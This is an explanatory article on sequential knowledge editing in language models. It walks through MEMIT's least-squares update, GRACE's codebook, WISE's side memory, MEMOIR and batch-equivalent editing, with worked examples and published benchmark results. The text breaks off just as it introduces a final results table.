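# Lifelong knowledge editing in language models: MEMIT, GRACE and WISE

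## What is lifelong knowledge editing, and how does MEMIT write facts into a model's weights?

Knowledge editing changes a trained language model's answers about chosen facts without retraining it. Lifelong (or sequential) knowledge editing does this to the same model hundreds or thousands of times in a row, as the world changes and users find errors.

Developers want such a tool because a model's knowledge ends with its training text. *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the project page for the editing method MEMIT by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, gives two wrong answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 as examples. The model put the star Arneb in the constellation Aquila instead of Lepus, and it named Mike Pence as the current US vice president after he had left office. Retraining a large model to fix such answers is usually too expensive. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on a small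 set of new examples, is cheaper but often makes it forget other things, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector called its hidden state. A stack of layers then updates these hidden states one layer at a time. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

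Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading this block as a memory. They sampled 160 rows of the first matrices in a 16-layer model and looked up the training passages that activated each row most. Annotators found a recognizable pattern for every row, such as passages about TV shows. The matching row of the second matrix favors particular next words, but these were only loosely linked to the passages. Even in the upper layers, the word a row favored most was the next word of the top passage only about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Editing methods use a coarser version of the idea, treating the whole vector that enters the second matrix as a key and the vector that comes out as its value. For example, a key that encodes "Michael Jordan" goes in, and a value that encodes facts about him, such as his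 sport, comes out.

Batch editing applies many edits in one joint calculation. Sequential editing applies them one after another, or in small groups, to a model that earlier edits have already changed. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) says that after sequential editing, the final model should give the new answer to every prompt that any edit covers and the original model's answer to everything else.

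Suppose an edit should make a model complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". Reliability is the share of edits that the final model reproduces on the prompts used to make them, so this edit counts if that exact prompt yields "baseball". Generalization is the same share on rephrased prompts, such as "What sport does Michael Jordan play professionally?" Locality, which some papers call specificity, is the extent to which answers to unrelated prompts stay unchanged. For example, the model should still answer "basketball" when asked about Kobe Bryant's sport.

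Most of the test facts come from two datasets. One is zsRE, which Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) built for extracting facts from text in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*. Crowd workers wrote question templates for 120 kinds of relation ("What is x's alma mater?"), which yielded over 30 million examples. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, used zsRE for editing and rephrased its questions by translating them into German and back. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, added other, randomly chosen questions to check locality.

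The second dataset, CounterFact, comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement to write into the model, such as that Liberty Island is in Scotland, to which the model assigns a low probability before the edit. Each record also has two rephrasings and ten prompts about neighbors, which are other subjects that share the original answer. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the Louvre is a neighbor. Meng and colleagues warn that the random questions in zsRE detect damage poorly, because an edit is most likely to cause unintended changes to closely related subjects.

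### From ROME to MEMIT

The paper that introduced CounterFact also introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that writes one fact into one feed-forward matrix. ROME computes a key for the subject and a value that makes the model produce the new answer. It then changes the matrix to return exactly that value for that key, while disturbing the old associations as little as possible. When ROME edited single facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the new answer became more likely than the old one in 100% of CounterFact cases and in 96.4% of rephrasings. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends this approach to thousands of facts at once and to several layers.

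Both methods use causal tracing to choose where to write. Causal tracing runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, which is normal, the model predicts "Seattle" and the experimenter records every hidden state. The second run adds random noise to the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" unlikely. The third run keeps the noise but restores one of the recorded hidden states. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that hidden state carried information the answer depends on.

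In GPT-2 XL, the middle layers at the subject's last token ("Needle" here, if the name ends in one token) had a strong effect. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, using 501 facts it already predicted correctly. They also froze the feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token in their noisy state. Restoring a hidden state in the lower layers then helped much less, which implies that the blocks above it contributed to the recall. The difference that freezing makes shrinks after layer 8, so MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8.

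Tracing may be a poor guide to which layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each with ROME at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, but editing these layers still changed the facts.

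Later work supports this. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) found that editing one fixed layer per model usually works nearly as well as editing the best layer for each fact, but that tracing often misses that layer. On one dataset of biographies, editing the best fixed layer of GPT-2 XL gave 83% accuracy on the edited prompts, compared with 69% for the layer that tracing picked. The link between tracing scores and editing success may also vary by model. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the two correlated across layers at 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another.

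Layers 3 to 8 are still a reasonable choice for GPT-J. Meng and colleagues tried other ranges and found that editing late layers worked considerably worse, as did editing attention blocks. Trial and error supports the choice of range, but there is much less support for the claim that the facts are stored there.

### How MEMIT computes an edit

MEMIT first finds a hidden state that would make the model produce the new answer. It takes the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 8, the last of the edited layers, and adds a vector δ to it. Gradient descent adjusts δ, with all weights fixed, until the model gives the desired answer a high probability. The optimization averages over several random texts placed before the prompt, so that the result does not depend on one context. On GPT-J it runs for 25 steps, and δ is kept below three quarters of the original hidden state's length. The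 original hidden state plus δ is the target for that fact.

The weights must now change so that the model reaches these targets by itself. Take a single layer first. Let W₀ be the second feed-forward matrix, let the columns of K₀ be the keys it already serves, and let the columns of V₀ be their values. MEMIT assumes that training left W₀ at the least-squares optimum, the matrix for which the squared difference between W₀K₀ and V₀ is smallest. Such a matrix satisfies the normal equation

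W₀K₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ.

Let K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts. The edited matrix W₀ + Δ should minimize the squared error on old and new pairs together:

‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖(W₀ + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖².

The normal equation for this larger problem is

(W₀ + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from it removes V₀ altogether:

Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (V₁ − W₀K₁)K₁ᵀ.

Now write R for V₁ − W₀K₁, the residual, which is the difference between the values the edits require and the values the weights now return. Write C₀ for K₀K₀ᵀ. Then

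Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The formula does not depend on the idealized assumption about training. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) derives the same result using only the goal of preserving the current outputs for old keys. In this framework, ROME and MEMIT share the objective of preserving old outputs while memorizing new ones, but ROME enforces the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT allows some error and minimizes it along with the changes to old outputs.

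C₀ protects the old knowledge. It records how heavily the old keys use each direction of the key space, and because it appears inside the inverse, it shrinks any change along the heavily used directions. The old keys aren't recorded during training, so MEMIT estimates C₀ from a sample. It collects 100,000 keys by running Wikipedia text through the model, averages the products kkᵀ, and multiplies the average by a weight λ, which is 15,000 for GPT-J. Since K₀K₀ᵀ is a sum over keys, this treats the layer as if it held 15,000 average old keys. When Meng and colleagues varied λ, higher values preserved unrelated answers and fluency better but made the edits less reliable and less general. The combined score peaked at a λ of around 10,000.

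C₀ protects typical text on average. It gives little protection to a subject whose key is close to the edited subject's key, because one rare subject hardly affects the average.

A small example makes the trade visible. Let W₀ = [1 0], a matrix with one row, so that each value is a single number. Let C₀ = diag(4, 1), which is what four old keys (1, 0) and one old key (0, 1) would give. The edit requires that a new key (1, 1) return 3. At present it returns 1, so the residual is 2. Adding K₁K₁ᵀ to C₀ gives a matrix with rows (5, 1) and (1, 2). Its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 5), all divided by 9. Therefore

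Δ = 2 × [1 1] × (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹ = [2/9 8/9] ≈ [0.22 0.89].

The edited matrix is [1.22 0.89], and the output for the new key moves from 1 to 2.11. It stops short of 3 because any further change would add more error on the old keys than it would remove on the new one. The change in the second direction is four times the change in the first, since the old keys use the second direction only a quarter as much. ROME, which requires the output to be exactly 3, would give Δ = [0.4 1.6], but the squared error on the old keys would be 3.2 instead of 0.99. If λ were ten times larger, C₀ would be too, and MEMIT's output would reach only 1.22.

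A real key has thousands of components (6,400 in GPT-2 XL), so MEMIT has far more room to place a new fact in directions where old keys rarely point, but it still makes the same kind of compromise.

MEMIT then spreads the edit over its six layers, on the reasoning that several small changes harm a model less than one large change. It starts with layer 3, which it changes to close one sixth of the gap between the current hidden state at layer 8 and the target. Layer 4 is assigned one fifth of the remaining gap, layer 5 one quarter, and so on, until layer 8 is assigned whatever is left. If every layer closed its full share, each would contribute one sixth of the original gap. As the example suggests, a layer usually falls short, and the shortfall is passed on to the later layers.

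After each step, MEMIT runs the prompts again to get new keys and hidden states. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that it does this because changing one block changes the input to every higher block.

The least-squares formula does not require spreading the update across several layers, and small batches can work without it. Gupta and colleagues edited a single layer with batches of CounterFact facts, which worked for up to 4,096 edits in GPT-J, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Llama 2 7B. For larger batches, using several layers helped GPT-J and GPT-2 XL but not Llama.

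### What the original tests found

Meng and colleagues first edited 10,000 facts from zsRE into GPT-J. MEMIT reached 96.7% efficacy, their term for reliability, and 89.7% on paraphrases. An edit counted only if the correct answer was the model's top prediction. Specificity, the share of unrelated questions answered correctly, was 26.6%, close to the unedited model's 27.0%. Plain fine-tuning of one layer came second, with 69.6% efficacy. ROME, which inserted the facts one at a time, ended with 21.0% efficacy and 0.9% specificity, so the model had lost most of the edits and nearly all the unrelated knowledge the test measured.

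The CounterFact experiments ranged from 1 to 10,000 edits. ROME performed well up to 10 edits but was getting worse by 32 edits. MEND, the method from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, trains a second network to predict weight changes. It did well on one edit, declined rapidly by six, and had lost all efficacy before 1,000. With few edits, ROME generalized somewhat better than MEMIT, probably because it requires each new fact to be stored exactly, but MEMIT was the best of the four methods at large numbers of edits. The table gives their results at 10,000 edits, including a run on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. The first three columns are percentages, and the last measures variety in the generated text, which drops when a model repeats itself.

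| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbors | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 |

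These percentages are easier to achieve than those for zsRE because an edit passes if the new answer is merely more probable than the true one, even if the model would generate something else entirely. ROME's scores of about 50% are what choosing between the two answers at random would give. MEMIT's worrying result is its score for neighbors, which fell by about ten points on both models. This loss had hardly shown up on zsRE's random questions.

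MEMIT is slow, but not prohibitively so. The 10,000 edits on GPT-J took 7.4 hours, including 6.5 hours to compute the target hidden states one by one. That step could run in parallel. ROME took 12.3 hours, and fine-tuning took about 29 minutes.

Meng and colleagues also tried MEMIT on facts someone might want to add. After they inserted the results of the November 2022 US elections, GPT-J reproduced all of them on the original prompts and 94% on rephrasings, by CounterFact's lenient standard. Another 289 edits about stars raised the model's accuracy in naming their constellations from 53% to 86%. Each edit works in only one direction, so a model edited with "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" needs a second edit for "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

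ROME's collapse in these tests is weak evidence against its way of writing a fact. ROME changed the weights 10,000 times and MEMIT changed them in a single pass, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the schedule. Meng and colleagues likewise suggested that fine-tuning beat both ROME and MEND on zsRE because it applied its objective only once. Gupta and colleagues later built EMMET, a batch version of ROME that keeps ROME's exact requirement, and it performed much like MEMIT in batches of up to 10,000. ROME's public code also mixed two kinds of key vector by mistake, and *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that a corrected version kept its performance much better over a sequence of edits to GPT-J.

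MEMIT inserted all 10,000 facts in one batch, so the test shows how many facts one rewrite of the weights can hold, but it does not test lifelong editing. MEMIT computed every target hidden state on the unedited model, and for CounterFact the researchers had first removed requests that contradicted each other. In lifelong editing, each new edit is applied to weights that earlier edits have changed, and a later edit can contradict an earlier one, for example when an office changes hands again. When Liu and colleagues applied MEMIT sequentially to Llama 3 8B, it had failed by 2,000 edits.

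## How do GRACE and WISE store edits without changing the original weights?

GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and add a separate store of edits at one layer. For each query, a test determines whether the model uses the store or the original layer. GRACE stores ready-made output vectors, while WISE stores a second, trainable set of weights.

### GRACE's codebook

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing), which attaches a codebook to one layer of a model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model made the mistake the entry corrects. The value is a vector that leads the model to the correct answer when it replaces the layer's usual output. The radius sets how close a new query's hidden state must be to the key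 for the entry to apply.

When a query reaches the layer, GRACE computes the Euclidean distance between the query's hidden state and every key. If the distance to the nearest key is less than that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the key's stored value. Otherwise the layer runs normally, and the model gives the same answer as before editing. In models that generate text, GRACE replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

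GRACE finds each value by gradient descent. It replaces the layer's output with a random vector, then adjusts that vector for 100 steps to make the correct answer more probable, keeping every weight fixed. This search resembles MEMIT's search for a target hidden state, but GRACE just stores the result.

GRACE stores a new edit by either adding an entry or expanding an existing one. Let d be the distance from the edit's hidden state to the nearest key, r the radius of that key, and r₀ the starting radius for new entries, which the user chooses. If the codebook is empty or d is greater than r + r₀, GRACE adds an entry with radius r₀. Otherwise, GRACE checks whether the nearest entry already gives the answer the edit requires. If it does, GRACE expands that entry's radius to r + r₀, which is enough to reach the new edit. If it gives a different answer, GRACE adds an entry for the new edit and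 splits the space between the two keys by setting both radii to d/2.

Suppose that r and r₀ are both 1 and a new edit is 1.5 away from an existing key. The two regions would overlap, since 1.5 is less than 2. If both edits have the same answer, the existing radius grows to 2 and the codebook stays the same size. If the answers differ, both radii become 0.75, so the regions only touch. A rephrasing 0.9 away from the older edit's key was within its radius before the split, but now gets the unedited model's answer.

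Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three models, the first of which was a 60-million-parameter version of the language model T5. After 1,000 zsRE edits, the codebook had only 137 keys. The edited model scored 0.96 on the edits by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. On Natural Questions, the dataset it had originally learned to answer, its score fell from 0.72 before editing to 0.69. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.82 on the edits and 0.56 on Natural Questions.

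The second model was a BERT classifier that sorts US Supreme Court documents by topic, and it needed correcting because the rules for assigning topics had changed over the decades. GRACE made 381 edits with 252 keys and ended with 0.82 accuracy on the edits, but accuracy on cases from 1982 to 1991 fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Evidently a codebook can also lower accuracy when its radii reach inputs that the model already handled correctly. The closest competitor, fine-tuning with periodic retraining on all past edits, did worse on the 1982 to 1991 cases (0.67).

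The third model was GPT-2 XL, and its edits replaced false sentences in biographies with true ones. Each true sentence was different, so the 1,392 edits required 1,341 keys. The model predicted ordinary web text as well afterward as before.

Looking up the codebook made T5 1.32 times slower on average in a test that built up about 4,500 entries. Because the computer compares a query with all keys in parallel, the slowdown stays constant as entries accumulate, until the codebook outgrows the available memory. Users can also inspect the codebook and undo an edit by deleting its entry, which is much harder after MEMIT has mixed thousands of edits into the same weights.

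### WISE's side memory

Wang and colleagues argue that where a method stores its edits limits what it can achieve. Methods that change the original weights damage other knowledge and earlier edits. Methods that retrieve stored vectors, such as GRACE, avoid this damage but generalize poorly. They call the difficulty of achieving reliability, generalization and locality together an "impossible triangle". With WISE, they try to achieve all three by training a copy of the weights instead of the originals.

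WISE copies the second feed-forward matrix of one late layer (layer 27 in Llama 2 7B, whose layers run from 0 to 31). Call the original matrix W and the copy, or side memory, W′. Edits change only W′. For a query whose key at this layer is k, WISE computes a routing score:

‖(W′ − W)k‖.

The score measures how far the layer's output would move if the model used the side memory. Before any edits, the two matrices are identical, so every query scores zero. During editing, WISE sets a threshold at the lowest score that any edit produces. It then sends queries that score above the threshold through W′ and all others through W. The threshold can only fall as edits accumulate, and a single low-scoring edit makes unrelated queries more likely to pass it.

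Ordinary training gives no guarantee that edits score higher than unrelated text, so WISE adds a margin loss. It pairs each edit with a piece of unrelated text. If their routing scores are sₑ and sᵤ, the loss at the default settings is

max(0, sᵤ − 5) + max(0, 20 − sₑ) + max(0, 10 − (sₑ − sᵤ)).

If the edit scores 12 and the unrelated text scores 7, the three terms are 2, 8 and 5, so the loss is 15. Training then pushes the edit's score up and the unrelated text's score down. The loss is zero once the edit scores at least 20 and the unrelated text at most 5.

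Wang and colleagues also tested WISE without this loss. After 1,000 edits, locality was 0.72 instead of 1.00, but reliability was 0.84 instead of 0.77 and generalization was 0.79 instead of 0.72. Protecting unrelated answers therefore makes some of WISE's edits fail.

Edits can also overwrite each other inside the side memory. WISE therefore divides the edits into groups and gives each group its own copy of the side memory, with a random mask that selects which weights training can change. By default there are two groups and each mask selects 20% of the weights, so the two masks share about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the weights.

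A little overlap between the masks seems to help. With five groups and masks of 20%, reliability after 1,000 edits was 0.73 when the masks could overlap and 0.64 when they could not. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared weights act as anchors that make the copies easier to combine.

WISE combines the copies with Ties-Merge, an existing technique for merging models. Ties-Merge first subtracts W from each copy to find each group's changes, and drops the least important changes. For each weight, it chooses a direction, up or down, and averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose one group raised a weight by 0.3 and another lowered it by 0.1. A plain average would raise it by 0.1, which weakens the first group's change and reverses the second's. Ties-Merge would keep the full 0.3. In a test with two groups of 50 edits, Ties-Merge gave a reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for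 plain averaging.

WISE comes in two versions. WISE-Merge keeps a single side memory and merges each new set of copies into it. Its overhead is fixed, and on Llama 2 7B it added 0.64% to the parameters and about 3% to the running time. WISE-Retrieve starts a new side memory whenever the current one is full. For each query, it computes a routing score for every side memory and uses the one with the highest score if that score passes the threshold. This avoids packing all edits into one matrix, but the overhead grows with the number of edits (about 7% more time after 3,000), and the model can use the wrong side memory.

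### How the methods compare after 1,000 edits

Wang and colleagues used each method to make 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 2 7B, one at a time except in the MEMIT batch run. The fine-tuning row shows a variant that penalizes changes to weights that earlier edits depended on.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE-Merge | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
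| MEMIT, one edit at a time | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| MEMIT, one batch | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning with penalty | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

In the two MEMIT rows, the method kept 69% of edits made in one batch but 4% of those made in sequence. Batch editing isn't a full substitute for sequential editing, though, because errors stay uncorrected while someone collects them.

WISE has the best balance in the table, mostly because of its locality. Fine-tuning with the penalty kept almost as many edits. On another model, Mistral 7B, MEMIT's single batch slightly beat WISE on reliability (0.73 to 0.70) and generalization (0.70 to 0.67). The perfect locality scores come from an easy test, however, because the unrelated prompts are general questions, such as who gets the golden boot in a tie, rather than questions about neighbors.

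GRACE's success on T5 and its generalization score of 0.08 in the WISE comparison come from different tests. In the main T5 test, the 1,000 edits were 200 questions in five phrasings each. Different phrasings of a question have the same answer, so they could expand the same key's radius, which is largely why 1,000 edits fit into 137 keys. To test generalization, Hartvigsen and colleagues took ten phrasings of each of 1,000 questions, randomly assigned half of all the phrasings to editing, and tested on the rest. GRACE had therefore usually been edited on several phrasings of a fact before it was tested on a new one, whereas in the WISE comparison it was edited on only one.

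The models also differ. GRACE edited T5 in its encoder, which processes the whole question at once. Llama 2 has only a decoder, so GRACE's key is the hidden state of the last token, which the model uses to predict the next word. Wang and colleagues argue that this vector represents a question's meaning poorly, so rephrased questions have vectors far from the original's. They also found that repeated splits shrank the radii quickly. Generalization was low with starting radii of 1, 3, 10 and even 500.

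GRACE's score on rephrasings fell to 0.08 probably in part because many rephrasings landed within the radius of some other edit's key and received the wrong value. Missed keys alone should leave the score near 0.36, because a rephrasing that misses every key gets the unedited model's answer. The unedited Llama 2 7B scored 0.36 on these questions, as did GRACE on rephrasings after a single edit.

How poorly GRACE generalizes depends on the dataset. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Lifelong Model Editing with Continuous Data-Adapter Association*, also applied 1,000 sequential edits to Llama 2 7B with GRACE. Generalization was 0.5% on zsRE but 63% on CounterFact. They blame GRACE's hard boundaries, since a small change in wording can move a query across one. Their own method, ELDER, trains a small network to blend several sets of added weights for each query, so that similar queries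 get similar blends. It reached about 90% on both datasets.

WISE doesn't depend on a single vector in this way, because its training changes the weights that process every token. But its advantage is smaller on tests that involve more than rephrasing. In one experiment on GPT-J, Wang and colleagues used short descriptions of recent subjects as edits, then checked whether the model assigned high probability to real Wikipedia text about those subjects. After 75 edits, it did so for 37% of the texts with WISE and 28% with GRACE, compared with 21% for the unedited model.

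### Does WISE overcome the impossible triangle?

Wang and colleagues claim that WISE can "overcome the impossible triangle". This is a fair description of its results for short sequences. After 100 edits to Llama 2 7B, it scored 0.90 on reliability, 0.81 on generalization and 1.00 on locality. The first two scores then fall steadily. Wang and colleagues also ran a longer test, with these results after 3,000 edits:

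| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.96 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| MEMIT, one batch | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| WISE-Merge | 0.58 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| WISE-Retrieve | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| WISE-Retrieve, oracle router | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The oracle always picks the side memory that contains the relevant edit, so its lead of about 14 points in reliability over ordinary WISE-Retrieve is due to WISE-Retrieve picking the wrong one. At 3,000 edits, the routing score picked the right side memory only about 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues think this is because zsRE questions resemble each other, so several side memories respond strongly to the same query. They then replayed some earlier edits while training each new side memory and added a penalty for responses to those edits. This raised routing accuracy to nearly 88% and the average of reliability and generalization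 by about 8%.

Even the oracle version fails on a quarter of the edits, so better routing alone would not fix every error. Many of WISE's wrong answers are partly right. Asked who designed Lahti Town Hall, one edited model answered "Wime Kaurismäki" instead of the requested "Aki Kaurismäki". Wang and colleagues take such cases as a sign that training had not fitted the edits well enough.

So WISE improves the trade-off among the three goals but does not remove it. It keeps locality by restricting when the edits apply, but it loses edits as the sequence grows. By 3,000 edits, WISE-Merge was no more reliable than MEMIT making its edits in a single batch, although it did far less damage to unrelated answers.

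### MEMOIR

*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from WISE's, combines a trained side memory with a separate record of each edit, as in GRACE. The side memory starts at zero instead of as a copy of the original layer, and its output is added to that layer's. More importantly, MEMOIR derives a mask for each edit from the prompt, whereas WISE assigns random masks to groups of hundreds of edits.

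To make a mask, MEMOIR averages the prompt's keys over all its tokens and subtracts the typical average for unrelated prompts. It then selects the largest components, 4,096 of 14,336 in Llama 3 8B. A shuffle maps the selected positions to other positions, and training changes only the weights attached to those. Without the shuffle, many edits would change the same weights, because many prompts activate the same strong components. The shuffle is the same for every prompt, so prompts with similar keys still get similar masks.

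MEMOIR stores the mask of every edit. For a new query, it computes a mask and finds the stored mask that shares the most positions with the new one. If they share at least 40%, the model applies the side memory through the stored mask, so that a rephrasing uses the same weights as the original edit. Otherwise it uses only the original layer. Two masks chosen at random would share about 29% of their positions (4,096 divided by 14,336), so the 40% threshold leaves a fairly narrow margin, and different edits still share many weights.

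After 1,000 zsRE edits on Llama 2 7B, MEMOIR scored 0.97 on reliability, 0.90 on generalization and 1.00 on locality. WISE scored much lower on the first two, at 0.77 and 0.72. The next table gives the same three scores, in the same order, for longer sequences of edits on Llama 3 8B.

| Method | 1,000 edits | 7,000 edits | 15,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1.00, 0.37, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.31, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.28, 1.00 |
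| WISE | 0.66, 0.64, 1.00 | 0.59, 0.57, 1.00 | 0.43, 0.41, 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.94, 0.85, 1.00 | 0.92, 0.85, 0.99 | 0.87, 0.78, 0.98 |

The Llama 3 comparison may understate WISE's performance, because the MEMOIR paper cut WISE's training from 70 steps per edit to 30 to save time. It made the same cut for MEMOIR, but WISE may need the extra steps more. The shorter training can't explain the gap on Llama 2, where the MEMOIR paper used the scores reported in the WISE paper.

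Much of MEMOIR's balance between reliability, generalization and locality comes from looking up the edit that matches each query. When Wang and colleagues removed that step and applied each query's own mask, reliability after 1,000 edits stayed at 0.94, but generalization fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and locality from 1.00 to 0.68. Mask size also matters, because small masks leave too few weights to hold an edit, while large ones make edits overwrite each other and are hard to tell apart.

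## Why do long sequences of edits damage a model, and can the damage be prevented?

A long sequence of edits can damage a model in two ways. The model can lose earlier edits as later ones are made, which is called forgetting. Its general abilities unrelated to the edits, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, can also break down, which is called model collapse. Methods that rewrite the original weights, such as MEMIT, risk both. GRACE and WISE leave those weights unchanged, so their main risk is forgetting.

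*Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes the usual pattern. Models edited repeatedly with ROME or MEMIT at first lost earlier edits and general abilities gradually, then abruptly lost nearly everything.

A model that collapses usually loses its edits too, but a model can also reproduce many edits and still be badly damaged. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made about 17,000 edits to Llama 3 8B from WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to Wikidata. With AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT explained below, the model still reproduced 63% of the edits, but its accuracy on questions that combine two facts fell from 26% to almost zero.

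### How a later edit undoes an earlier one

The small example used for MEMIT's formula also shows how forgetting starts. The first edit required an output of 3 for the key (1, 1). It changed the weights from [1 0] to [1.22 0.89], which raised the output from 1 to 2.11. Suppose a second edit requires the key (0, 1) to return 0. That key currently returns 0.89, so the residual is −0.89.

Applied afresh, MEMIT's formula includes the statistics of the old keys, C₀ = diag(4, 1), and the new key, but not the first edit's key. The update is

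Δ = −0.89 × [0 1] × diag(4, 2)⁻¹ = [0 −0.44].

The weights become [1.22 0.44], and the first edit's output falls from 2.11 to 1.67. This happens because the two keys overlap in their second component, where the formula does not preserve the first edit.

An obvious remedy is to add the first edit's key to the protected statistics. The matrix to invert then has rows (5, 1) and (1, 3), the update is [0.06 −0.32], and the first edit's output falls only to 1.86. But the second edit's output is now 0.57 instead of 0.44, further from the requested 0.

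The resulting weights, [1.29 0.57], are exactly what MEMIT would have computed by making both edits in one batch. In *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show that updates of this kind match the single-batch solution after any number of edits, provided that each edit's key and target stay fixed. Their method, RLSEdit, adds a penalty on the total distance from the original weights. They report that after 10,000 edits to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, it retained early edits and general abilities better than strong earlier editors did.

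Even the joint solution involves some loss, since it reaches 1.86 rather than 2.11. Keeping better track of earlier edits can prevent the avoidable part of forgetting, but edits with overlapping keys still require a compromise.

### Batch-equivalent editing

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues derived an upper bound on how much t sequential edits can increase the Frobenius norm of an edited matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the table, C_r is the length of the longest residual and C_k is the length of the longest key. λ_min measures how heavily the old keys use their least-used direction, and α is a similar minimum for the average key. The last column applies the three updates to a 1×1 matrix, with C₀, every key and every residual equal to 1.

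| Treatment of earlier edits | Largest possible growth | Growth in the one-number case after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | C_r t / (2√λ_min) | 5,000 |
| Keys added to the protected statistics | (C_r C_k / α)(1 + log t) | about 8.8 |
| Batch-equivalent | C_r C_k / α | just under 1 |

The last two treatments protect the same keys. They differ in which model supplies the keys and residuals. Methods that only extend the protected statistics take them from the edited model, so each new edit requires a change from wherever the earlier edits have left it. Batch-equivalent editing takes them from the original model and subtracts whatever the earlier edits already contribute:

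Δⱼ = Δⱼ₋₁ + (rⱼ − Δⱼ₋₁kⱼ) kⱼᵀ Aⱼ⁻¹.

Here Δⱼ is the total change to the original weights after j edits, rⱼ is the new edit's residual on the original weights, and Aⱼ is C₀ plus the products kkᵀ of all the edits' keys. In the one-number case, where the same request arrives 10,000 times, batch-equivalent editing soon makes almost no further changes, while the other method keeps adding small ones.

The two treatments would give the same result if the keys and targets were fixed, as they did in the two-edit example. They differ because methods such as MEMIT compute each target on the current model, so the targets change as the model changes.

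Logarithmic growth is too slow to explain collapse by itself, since going from 1,000 to 10,000 edits raises log t by only 2.3. When Liu and colleagues ran MEMIT with the earlier keys protected, the weight norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, and sentiment-classification accuracy fell sharply at the same time. They explain that the bounds treat the lengths of keys and residuals as constants, but in a model close to collapse these lengths can grow with the weights. This suggests a feedback loop in which damaged weights distort the residuals, so the next update does more damage. Batch-equivalent editing avoids the loop by going back to the original model, and this probably explains its success better than the growth rates do.

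The bounds are also long-run results. The last two require the edits' keys to cover every direction of the key space. In Llama 3 8B, a key has 14,336 components, so 10,000 edits are too few.

The experiments are more persuasive. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B one at a time, using the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT. An edit counted as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All figures are percentages.

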